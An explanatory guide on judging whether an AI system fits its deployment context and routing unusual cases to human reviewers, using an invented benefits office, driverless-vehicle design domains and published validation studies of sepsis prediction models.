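# Checking whether an AI system fits its deployment context, and routing unusual cases to people

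## What fit and escalation mean

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to read medical scans, drive taxis, decide benefit claims and answer customers. Before such software acts on its own, somebody has to do a fit check, which means checking whether it suits the setting where it will work. A program that reads scans well at the hospital that supplied its training data may read them badly at another hospital with different machines and patients. Even a system that suits its setting will meet some cases it should not decide alone, so somebody also has to settle what happens to those. Usually they go to a person, which is called escalation.

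An invented benefits office receives 1,000 applications in an eight-hour day. Its software reads each application and the attached documents, then grants or refuses benefits. Working alone, the software decides 92% of applications correctly. Each day, the other 80 applicants are either refused benefits they qualify for or granted payments that the office will later want back. A human review takes 12 minutes, so one caseworker working without breaks can review 40 applications a day, and reviewing all of them would take 25 caseworkers. The office wants to use far fewer, but it does not know in advance which 80 applications the software will get wrong.

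### Model, system and deployment context

The model is the trained component. In the benefits office, it takes in the text of an application and returns "grant" or "refuse" with a confidence score. The system is the model plus everything that makes it usable: the scanner that turns paper forms into text, the feed of income records from the tax authority, the screen that shows the result, and the staff who operate all of this. If the income feed runs a month behind, the system refuses people who have just lost their jobs, even though the model is no worse than before.

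For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between "model" and "system" was often unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement in which the software combines them). A system adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU AI Act makes much the same distinction, since a model needs additions such as a user interface before it counts as a system. Neither definition mentions staff, but anyone judging a deployment has reason to include them, because their mistakes affect applicants just as the model's do.

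The distinction can matter legally. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because the components they had built around the model had led it to produce the material.

The deployment context is the people, inputs, conditions, decisions and consequences that surround the system. For the benefits office, that means applicants who may be filling in the form in their second language, the documents they send, the end-of-month rush, the decision to grant or refuse benefits, and the rent that goes unpaid after a wrong refusal. The same fault can do different damage in different contexts. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), illustrates this with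 language models' tendency to make things up. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. If the system can also act, it may then pay the wrong refund.

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, and a model's benchmark score is often the first number a buyer sees. The score measures the model together with the software the testers used to run it, and even simple software can change the result a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that the model scored 62.7% when the software let it carry forward notes of its own choosing. The same model scored 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had already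 described a similar jump for an older model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Finished products also differ from the tested model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the consumer chat page and the API, which programmers use to reach a model directly. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and the gap reached 19 points for one system on one benchmark. Rankings could also change. On a commonsense test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but fell slightly behind it on the chat page. The companies do not disclose exactly which version of a model answers on the chat page, so part of the gap may come from different models.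 Either way, a buyer cannot assume that the published score applies to the purchased product.

A model can do much worse with real users than it does when tested alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess at home, some with the help of a language model and some with whatever they would normally use. Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the group without them. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user opened with only part of the necessary information. The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did with them; in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions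 while its users scored below 20%. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, so the gap may be a different size for them, but the reason for testing with real users still applies.

Even when accuracy is measured on the right kind of case, it doesn't show how much harm each type of error does or how predictions are presented to the people who use them. Microsoft Research's *AI Models vs. AI Systems* describes a model that predicted, after three sessions of online therapy, whether a patient's symptoms would improve by the end of the programme. It was 87% accurate. A wrong prediction of improvement could leave a struggling patient without extra help, while a wrong prediction of no improvement would only take up a coach's time, so a clinic might reasonably accept more errors of the second type to have fewer of the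 first. Showing a coach a single list of predictions for all their patients also risked discouraging the coach, whereas a prediction inside a patient's profile appeared alongside other clinical information.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a set of cognitive benchmarks but still calls it "absolutely critical" to evaluate a system on the important workflows of its own deployment. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a four-stage method for doing this, which an organisation can use to build an assessment around its own goals.

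### The basic terms

Fit is how well a system's tested abilities and limits match a stated deployment context. The benefits software fits the office if tests show that it handles the forms, documents and applicants that the office gets. Software that nobody has tested on housing claims has no established fit for them, and nobody can judge fit until someone has written down the context. The written set of conditions under which a system is meant to operate is called its operational design domain. One way to gather evidence of fit is a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but its outputs stay hidden and don't affect those cases.

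Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a system and the data it receives in use. Suppose the software was trained on claims from salaried workers. If a local factory closes, the office may suddenly receive hundreds of claims from people who now drive for delivery apps. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists several reasons why a new input may differ from the training data: no training set contains every situation, sensors break, some people craft inputs to mislead the model, and conditions change over time. A fit check can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the software.

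An anomalous case is an input outside the conditions tested, such as an application in a language the testers never tried, or one on which the system is unusually likely to be wrong. Escalation means passing a case from the system to a person who can decide it, as when the software sends that application to a caseworker's queue. The caseworker who opens it is the reviewer. Forwarding the file to a clerk with no authority to grant the claim is not escalation, because the clerk can't decide the case.

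Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides without review, and the remaining share is the review rate. If the office's software decides 900 of the day's 1,000 applications and escalates 100, coverage is 90% and the review rate is 10%. Coverage needs a second number beside it, the error rate among the cases the system kept, which researchers call selective risk. In symbols, let s(X) be 1 when the system keeps case X and 0 when it passes the case on. Then, as *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) sets out,

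coverage = P[s(X) = 1]

selective risk = E[loss | s(X) = 1]

Here the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so its average over the kept cases is their error rate. A system that keeps fewer cases may not have a lower error rate on them if the cases themselves get worse. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five language models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the main subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about "this chief". Removing the subject reduced coverage from 98.3% to 66.3%, mostly because the models asked what the question was about. The error rate on the questions they did answer rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

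A minimal risk condition is the safest state a system can stay in when it cannot continue operating, such as a driverless car parked at the side of the road. For the benefits office, it means suspending the decision and keeping the application open until a reviewer reaches it. Each day of suspension can still harm an applicant, for example one with rent due on Friday.

### Unfamiliar, hard and confidently wrong

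People often use "unusual cases" to mean three situations that need different treatment. The first is a case unlike any the testers tried, such as a claim to the benefits software under a disability scheme that began last month. The second is a common but hard case, such as a claim from a self-employed plasterer whose tax return and bank statements disagree. The third is a routine case that the software gets wrong, such as when it misreads a hospital porter's weekly payslip as a monthly one and grants the money with a confidence score of 0.98.

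*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between unfamiliar and hard cases with software that identifies bird species. A picture of an apple is outside the software's domain, while a blurred picture of a bird is inside it but too poor for a reliable answer. Hendrickx and colleagues call declining the apple "novelty rejection" and declining the blurred bird "ambiguity rejection". More training data may eventually make a novel case familiar, but it often doesn't help with an ambiguous one. For example, if the benefits form has no field for the fact that decides a claim, two applications can be identical on paper and still deserve opposite answers.

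The porter's claim belongs with neither, because it doesn't look odd and the software has not signalled any doubt. Language models make errors of this sort even on well-known facts. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) lists cases where a model gave a wrong answer with a probability of at least 0.97, including one on who directed *Star Wars*. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that a significant proportion of false answers persisted at high certainty even when the model had the correct knowledge. The wording of an answer also gives little warning. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than plain ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging was only a little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The study was small and ran its reasoning models at their lowest reasoning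 setting, so stronger configurations may do better.

The office can catch the new disability claim by comparing it with what the testers covered, and it can catch the plasterer's claim by using a confidence score that drops when the evidence conflicts. Both checks will miss the porter's claim. That claim counts as an anomalous case only if something about it makes an error unusually likely, such as a payslip layout that the software repeatedly misreads. Somebody has to discover that pattern by checking decisions that the software made with full confidence.

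### How the fit check and escalation connect

The fit check determines where the system may act alone. Suppose the office tests its software and finds that its 92% overall accuracy combines very different results for two groups. The software gets 855 of the 900 daily claims from salaried workers right, or 95%, but only 65 of the 100 from self-employed people. The office can then send all 100 self-employed claims to reviewers, which takes 20 hours of work a day. This avoids 35 of the software's 80 daily errors, while sending reviewers 100 claims picked at random would avoid about eight.

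Escalation has to handle what remains, including the 45 salaried claims that the software would still get wrong. No rule about types of applicant will identify these claims, so the office needs a signal from the individual claim. It will sometimes escalate a claim that the software got right.

Escalation cannot make up for a very poor fit. If the software were moved to an office where it decided only 40% of claims correctly, it would get 600 of the day's 1,000 wrong. Even if it could identify all 600, reviewing them would take 120 hours a day, which is the work of 15 caseworkers, when 25 could decide every claim by hand. In practice it could not identify them all. Many escalation rules depend on the model's own confidence, and Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such a rule is only as good as that confidence measure. The office would have little reason to trust the confidence scores of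 a model that is wrong about most claims. The remedy in that case is to refuse the deployment or narrow it.

A system that fits its context well still needs escalation. At 99% accuracy, the software would decide ten claims a day wrongly, or 2,500 over a year of 250 working days, and a new scheme or factory closure would bring claims that the tests never covered. Reviewers also make mistakes, so *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in businesses, treats human review as part of the operating policy being evaluated. The figure that matters to applicants is joint reliability, the share of all cases that the system and its reviewers together decide correctly.

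## Describing the deployment and comparing it with what the system was built for

To judge fit, the deployer compares its own description of the setting where the system will work with the developer's description of the uses the system was designed and tested for. The deployer can do this before running the system on any applications, and the comparison may rule out part of the deployment.

### Writing down the context

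A description of the benefits office could look like this.

| Item | Entry for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Decision | Grant or refuse benefits |
| People affected | 1,000 applicants a day, about 900 salaried and 100 self-employed, some writing in their second language; families who depend on the payments |
| Inputs and their sources | Forms, typed or scanned from paper; payslips, tax returns and bank statements, some of them phone photos; tax authority income records up to a month old |
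| Operating conditions | Eight-hour days, a rush at the end of the month, occasional new schemes |
| What happens after each output | A decision letter goes out overnight. A grant starts payments, and a refused applicant has to appeal |
| Cost of each error | Wrong refusal: rent goes unpaid during the appeal. Wrong grant: the office asks for money back that the applicant may have spent |
| Time available | Ten working days under the office's rules, less if rent is due |
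| Who can take over | Three caseworkers with authority to grant or refuse, who can review 120 applications a day between them |

Each entry has to be specific enough to compare with what the system was built for. An entry such as "some documents are phone photos" lets the office check whether the supplier tested the software on phone photos, whereas "applicants send supporting documents" would be true of any benefits office. The row on what happens after each output is easy to leave out because it concerns the post room more than the software. But if letters go out overnight, nobody has time to catch a wrong refusal before the applicant reads it. Holding refusals for a day would give staff time to catch these errors without changing the model.

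The project manager probably won't know all of this. Caseworkers know about the phone photos, and people who have appealed know how long an appeal takes. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, suggests involving end users and potentially affected communities, partly to check an organisation's assumptions about the context.

### The operational design domain

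Engineers of driverless vehicles have standard ways of describing where a system should work. *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering association SAE International, ties each automated feature to an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work. These can include weather, location, time of day and traffic, according to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023).

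One of SAE's examples is a traffic-jam feature that drives by itself on a motorway in dense traffic. When the traffic clears, the car has left its ODD and a human has to drive. The designers didn't build the feature for an open road, even though that may be easier for the human. The feature is at Level 3 on SAE's scale, so a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 feature, such as one that drives only within a marked-out city centre, must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

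The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts ODD conditions under three headings. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as roads and junctions. Environmental conditions include weather, light and data connections. Dynamic elements include other traffic and the vehicle itself. The entries below are for an invented city shuttle, and its daylight and speed limits come from a sample ODD in Standardland's glossary entry *ODD*.

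| Heading | Sample entry | How the shuttle can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped roads in the city centre, no roundabouts | Satellite position compared with a stored map |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight, no snow | Clock, light sensor, cameras |
| Environmental conditions | Working data connection | Regular test messages to the control room |
| Dynamic elements | Shuttle's own speed no higher than 25 mph | Wheel-speed sensors |

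The ODD describes the conditions the vehicle was designed for. ISO calls the real conditions where the vehicle will operate the target operational domain. If the city gets snow ten days a year, the target domain includes snow, even though the shuttle's ODD excludes it. ISO expects the target domain to be larger than the ODD in practice, because no ODD can list everything that happens on a street. When it is larger, ISO requires measures to reduce the risk. The operator could keep the shuttle in the depot on snowy days, but the shuttle would still need a way to stop safely if snow began during a trip.

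The comparison has to be repeated when the system moves to a new setting. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs describes a draft text from the UN's work in this field on operational design domains (ODDs), the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. The draft would let a vehicle enter a new area without a change to its ODD if the area falls within the existing limits and somebody has considered the conditions there. An area with different traffic laws or driving behaviour would require an amendment to the safety case, the documented argument that the vehicle is safe. Similarly, a second benefits office might use the same forms as the first but apply different rules on savings.

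### Why the system must be able to observe its limits

The shuttle table has a third column because a limit doesn't protect anyone if nothing detects that the vehicle has crossed it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its ODD. These include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings, type of road and, where applicable, geographical area. At a boundary, the vehicle must stop in a minimal risk condition and warn its operator, if it has one. It must also anticipate leaving its ODD, because a vehicle that detects fog only after entering it would have to stop there.

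The alternative is to have a person watch for when the system reaches its limits. Under rules on driver assistance systems available through EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the driver is expected to stay in control at all times because the system may not recognise some environmental conditions. An organisation that writes a limit its software cannot check also needs a person to watch for it, whether or not it meant to rely on one.

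"Straightforward claims only" would be a poor limit for the benefits software, because the software would have to judge the claim in order to find out whether it was allowed to judge it. The office could use limits like these instead:

- The applicant has ticked "salaried" and attached a payslip.
- The form is the current version.
- The tax authority's income record is less than a week old.

These checks can still go wrong. Someone with a salaried job who delivers meals in the evening may tick "salaried" and leave out the second income, so the office needs to know how often this answer is wrong.

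Numerical limits are easier to check. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) warns against "fuzzy" boundaries, and the standards body ASAM requires the conditions in its machine-readable ODD format to be measurable and verifiable. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, gives an image-analysis example in which experts set limits on each image's brightness, the photographed part's rotation (30 degrees either way) and its shift within the picture (5 millimetres).

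An input can satisfy every written limit and still be unlike anything in the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers aircraft that land using cameras, points out that limits on position, speed or weather do not always match the limits relevant to the model. Engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task. A salaried applicant may meet all three of the office's conditions but submit a payslip in a layout that was not in the training data. The office needs a run-time check on the input itself to catch that application.

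### What the developer's documents can show

Several kinds of document may describe what the developer built the system for. A model card is a short report on a trained model that normally lists its intended uses, the uses its developers advise against, and test results, ideally broken down by group. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A system card covers the model and the components around it. Developers of large language models use system cards largely to report safety tests, so even a long one may contain nothing about payslips.

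The manufacturer of a medical device states its intended use, which covers what the device is for and usually which patients it suits and who should operate it. Software intended to help a radiologist find lung nodules in adults has not been established as suitable for children, or for reading scans without a radiologist. Doctors call use outside the approved purpose "off-label". *Map*, NIST's guide to putting part of its framework into practice, applies the term to AI systems and recommends reviewing off-label uses, especially in high-risk settings.

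Instructions for use also state what the deployer has to provide. The European Commission's regulation on automated vehicles requires an operating manual that covers maintenance, operating restrictions such as a dedicated lane, environmental conditions such as "no snow", and whether the vehicle needs a remote operator. The manufacturer has to submit the manual when applying for approval and make it available to the vehicle's owner. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* describes a standard that divides responsibility in the same way, with manufacturers supplying a defined ODD and operators keeping the system within it.

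These documents are evidence of what the developer intended and what it tested, which can differ. A card may list housing claims as an intended use but report no test results for them. Only test results count as evidence that the system fits the deployment. The deployer should also check that the document describes the version on sale, since a card for last year's model may be wrong about this year's.

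### Matches, mismatches and unknowns

Suppose the benefits office now has the supplier's documents and sets them beside its own description.

| Item | The office | The supplier's documents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Software grants or refuses alone | Tests of automatic grants and refusals | Match |
| Paper forms | Current form, scanned at 300 dots per inch | Tests on the same form and resolution | Match |
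| Applicants | 10% self-employed | Training and tests on salaried workers only | Mismatch |
| Income records | Up to a month old | Records must be less than a week old | Mismatch |
| Language | Some applicants write in their second language | No results by language | Unknown |
| Phone photos | Some documents | An intended use, but no results | Unknown |
| Cost of errors | A wrong refusal usually does more harm | One accuracy figure for both kinds of error | Unknown |
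| Takeover | Caseworkers can open the original documents | Reviewers need the original documents | Match |

After a match, the office can move on to local tests, which the system may still fail. The office should record which document and software version supported the match, and check again when the system or the deployment changes. For example, if it buys new scanners, it should recheck the second row.

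If the office finds a mismatch, it must change the system, change its own working conditions, exclude the affected cases or refuse the deployment before launch. It could send all self-employed applicants to caseworkers, which would use 100 of the 120 reviews they can do each day. It could also send them every salaried applicant who changed jobs in the past month, because the income record may still show the old salary. But if there are 50 of those applicants a day, the caseworkers would have 30 more reviews than they can do. Getting more up-to-date records from the tax authority may be cheaper than hiring another caseworker.

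An unknown should count as outside the permitted use until someone resolves it. Nobody has checked the unknowns in this table for problems, so the lack of reported problems is no reason to treat them as matches. The office can ask the supplier for results by language, and if there are none, it can measure them on its own applications. Until then, applications with phone photos go to a caseworker or the office asks for a better copy.

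Excluding cases may not be enough. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* suggests that developers who cannot show that a vehicle is safe enough in the conditions they have defined may need to restrict those conditions further. With enough restrictions, too few cases may remain to justify buying the software.

### Predicting the wrong quantity

The comparison needs one more row, for the quantity that the system predicts. The office wants to know whether an applicant qualifies for benefits, but suppose the supplier trained its software to reproduce caseworkers' past decisions. If 60 of 1,000 past decisions were wrongful refusals, software that copied all 1,000 would score 100% against them and wrongly refuse the same 60 people. Testing against more such decisions would not reveal the problem. The office would need to have experienced caseworkers decide a sample of claims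 afresh, and then compare the software's answers with theirs.

A well-known example of this mismatch comes from US healthcare. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined commercial software that helped hospitals choose patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes were meant for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Sicker people tend to need more treatment, which raises the cost of their care, but less money was spent on Black patients than on White patients who were equally ill, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

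The researchers used records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. They compared Black and White patients with the same risk score on later costs and on health, using measures such as the number of chronic illnesses and blood pressure. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking only the cost predictions would have revealed little wrong. But at the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

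Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software did not use race as an input, so removing race from the data could not have solved the problem. A buyer could have spotted the mismatch without patient records by writing what the deployment called for, "health needs", beside what the software predicted, "next year's costs".

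The researchers then worked with the software's developer, which found the same bias in a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. Changing the predicted quantity to a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%, measured by how many more chronic illnesses Black patients had than White patients with the same scores. NIST now lists the study among its references for describing an AI system's context. The same check applies to any system trained on a stand-in, such as arrests as a measure of crime or clicks as a measure of usefulness.

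### General-purpose models

The comparison is harder when the supplier builds its product on a general-purpose language model. The same model may write poems, correct code and summarise tax returns, so its developer cannot describe every deployment. NIST uses a definition of validation that requires objective evidence for a specific intended use or application. By that definition, nobody can validate such a model for every use, but the supplier can validate a benefits product that uses it.

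The company that turns the model into a product therefore has to write the missing description of intended use. For the benefits software, that means stating which forms the model reads, which instructions it receives, which records it can open and which answers it may return. If the office assembles the product itself, the office has to write this description. The model developer's card is still useful for general weaknesses, but it can't be used to fill in the supplier's column for a product the developer has never seen.

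*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the ODD from driving to AI systems in general, including models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. This would give suppliers a common list of conditions to fill in. Limits are harder to define for language than for a road network, because no sensor measures how unusual a request is the way a rain gauge measures rain. A supplier can partly avoid this problem by restricting what the product accepts and returns. Software that accepts only the current benefits form and can return only "grant", "refuse" or "send to a caseworker" can be used outside its intended purpose in fewer ways than an open chat window. Applicants could still write almost anything in the form's free-text box, however.

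### The NIST Map function and the decision to proceed

NIST's framework divides the management of AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Map is where an organisation establishes the context, and it has five parts:

1. Understand the purpose, users, setting, applicable laws and the organisation's tolerance for risk.
2. Categorise the system by its task and methods, and document its knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output.
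3. Examine expected benefits and costs, and specify the scope of use.
4. Map the risks and benefits of every component, including third-party software and data.
5. Estimate how likely and how large the effects on people and society will be.

The benefits office's tables cover much of the first three but little of the fourth, so the office would still have to ask what happens if the supplier replaces the underlying language model. For the fifth, it would need figures such as the number of wrongly refused applicants who fall behind on rent.

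The result is an initial "go/no-go" decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. NIST advises organisations to set a maximum tolerable risk and to keep the decision independent of stakeholders' financial or reputational interests. It also suggests considering alternatives without AI, and considering a "no-go" if mapping the risks is prohibitively difficult. The framework, which NIST is revising, doesn't prescribe a maximum, so two offices could fill in identical tables and reach opposite decisions. That is a good reason to set the maximum before the supplier's demonstration.

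For the benefits office, a sensible decision at this point would be "no-go" for self-employed applicants and "go" for local tests on salaried ones. Those tests would treat phone photos and second-language applications as separate groups. The software would not yet decide any real claims, and the office would meanwhile ask the tax authority for more recent income records.

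## Testing the system on local cases before it acts

Local validation means measuring how well a system performs on cases from the place where it will be used. The benefits office has cleared the supplier's software for local tests on salaried claims, and it can run these tests in three stages. The office tries the software on old claims, then on new claims with the software's answers hidden, and finally on a few real decisions that a caseworker checks before the letter goes out. Mistakes in the first two stages don't affect applicants, so the office wants to find as many problems as possible before the third.

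### From old records to live cases

For the retrospective test, the office draws 600 salaried claims at random from last year's archive. Experienced caseworkers decide each one without seeing the original decision or the software's answer. At 12 minutes a claim, this is 15 days' work for one caseworker. The office then compares the caseworkers' decisions with the software's answers, looking separately at typed forms, scanned forms and claims with phone photos.

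Old records can make the software look more accurate than it is. Suppose the tax authority corrected an applicant's income record three weeks after the claim arrived. The archive holds the corrected record, so the test gives the software information that nobody had at the time. The office has to rebuild each file as it stood when the claim arrived, and if it can't, it should assume the measured accuracy is too high.

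The next step is a silent trial, in which the software would process about 9,000 live salaried claims over ten working days while caseworkers decided all of them as usual. This can expose problems that don't show up in tidy archived data. For example, the income feed may stop at weekends, or phone photos may arrive an hour after the form, so that the software decides on an incomplete file. *High Time for Pathology AI*, on software that reads tissue samples, lists technical reliability, response times, data compatibility and possible failure modes among the things hospitals can assess this way. The office should have an experienced caseworker review the claims where software and staff disagreed, plus a random sample where they agreed, because both can be wrong.

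Limited use with review can show what people will do with the software's answers, which a silent trial can't. The software might propose decisions on 50 claims a day, with a caseworker checking each one. The office would learn whether checking a proposal is quicker than deciding from scratch, and whether caseworkers start approving proposals without opening the documents. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found similar problems, including extra workload, poor fit with existing routines and signs that staff trusted the output too readily.

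A system can also work better within a workflow than its accuracy figures suggest. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two children's emergency departments that introduced alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alert to a nurse prompted a short team meeting about the child. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported, but after the alerts began, children with sepsis received their first fluids an average of 16.7 minutes sooner. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have helped, and the fall in deaths was too small to rule out chance.

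The software's accuracy is harder to measure once staff can see its output. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes this problem at Duke University Hospital, where an alert may lead doctors to treat a patient who never develops sepsis. Nobody can tell whether the alert was false or the treatment prevented sepsis. At the benefits office, a caseworker who sees "refuse" on the screen may be more inclined to refuse. The silent trial is therefore the office's last chance to compare the software's output with decisions it hasn't influenced.

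### What the measures mean

Researchers have tested some sepsis models at many hospitals, so these models offer unusually detailed evidence on local validation. A sepsis model gives each patient a score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model alerts staff to 200 patients, 24 of whom have it.

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model catches: 24 of 30, or 80%.
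- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert: 794 of 970, or 82%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are right: 24 of 200, or 12%.

PPV depends heavily on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 100 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 33%. A vendor's PPV from a hospital where sepsis is common will therefore be too high for a hospital where it is less common, even if the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.

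Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients, and researchers usually measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Pick one patient with sepsis and one without, both at random. The AUROC is the probability that the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score:

AUROC = P(score of a random case > score of a random non-case)

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The measure needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing models but can't show how many alerts staff will get.

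The result also depends on which patients are in the test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of the current sepsis model from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the north-eastern US. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who made up about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. In 68% of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Most of those patients were presumably easy to rank below someone with sepsis, which raises the overall AUROC without helping a doctor on the ward.

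A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have sepsis. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving all of a well-calibrated model's predicted risks would make them too low but leave the AUROC unchanged. Epic's model gives scores from 0 to 100 that look like percentages, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity in their hospitals was 9.

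All of these measures become unreliable in small groups. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions in the same trial, one patient had sepsis under each of two definitions. The AUROC for the group was 0.80 under one definition and 0.04 under the other, and the published uncertainty ranges around both were misleadingly narrow. A single case is weak evidence of how well the system works for obstetric patients in general. The benefits office would have a milder version of this problem if only 30 of its 600 test claims included phone photos. If the system got 28 of them right, its accuracy would be 93%, and one more mistake would lower it to 90%. The office can pull more claims with photos from the archive, and it should report the number of claims beside every percentage.

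### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%, and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

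At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model alerted on 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it caught. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

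University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation for the gap. Epic had used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, but billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. The two analyses therefore measured different things. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but thought its measure was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

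A later study of about 77,000 adults at University of Michigan hospitals, described in University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024), showed how much the timing matters. When the researchers counted predictions from every stage of the hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. Dutta and colleagues cite a baseline AUROC of 0.62 from the same study. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, when the researchers kept only predictions made before treatment began. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The corrected income record in the benefits archive creates the same problem.

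The model's performance also varied between hospitals. Malcom reports on a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to detect in very sick patients, who may have similar symptoms for other reasons.

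*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives separate results for the nine hospitals. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 at a hospital where 12.0% of encounters involved sepsis to 0.72 at one where 4.0% did. It tended to be lower where sepsis was more common, but the pattern was loose, since another hospital with a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of only 0.60. A buyer who knew the local sepsis rate could have guessed whether the system would perform worse there than elsewhere, but not how much worse.

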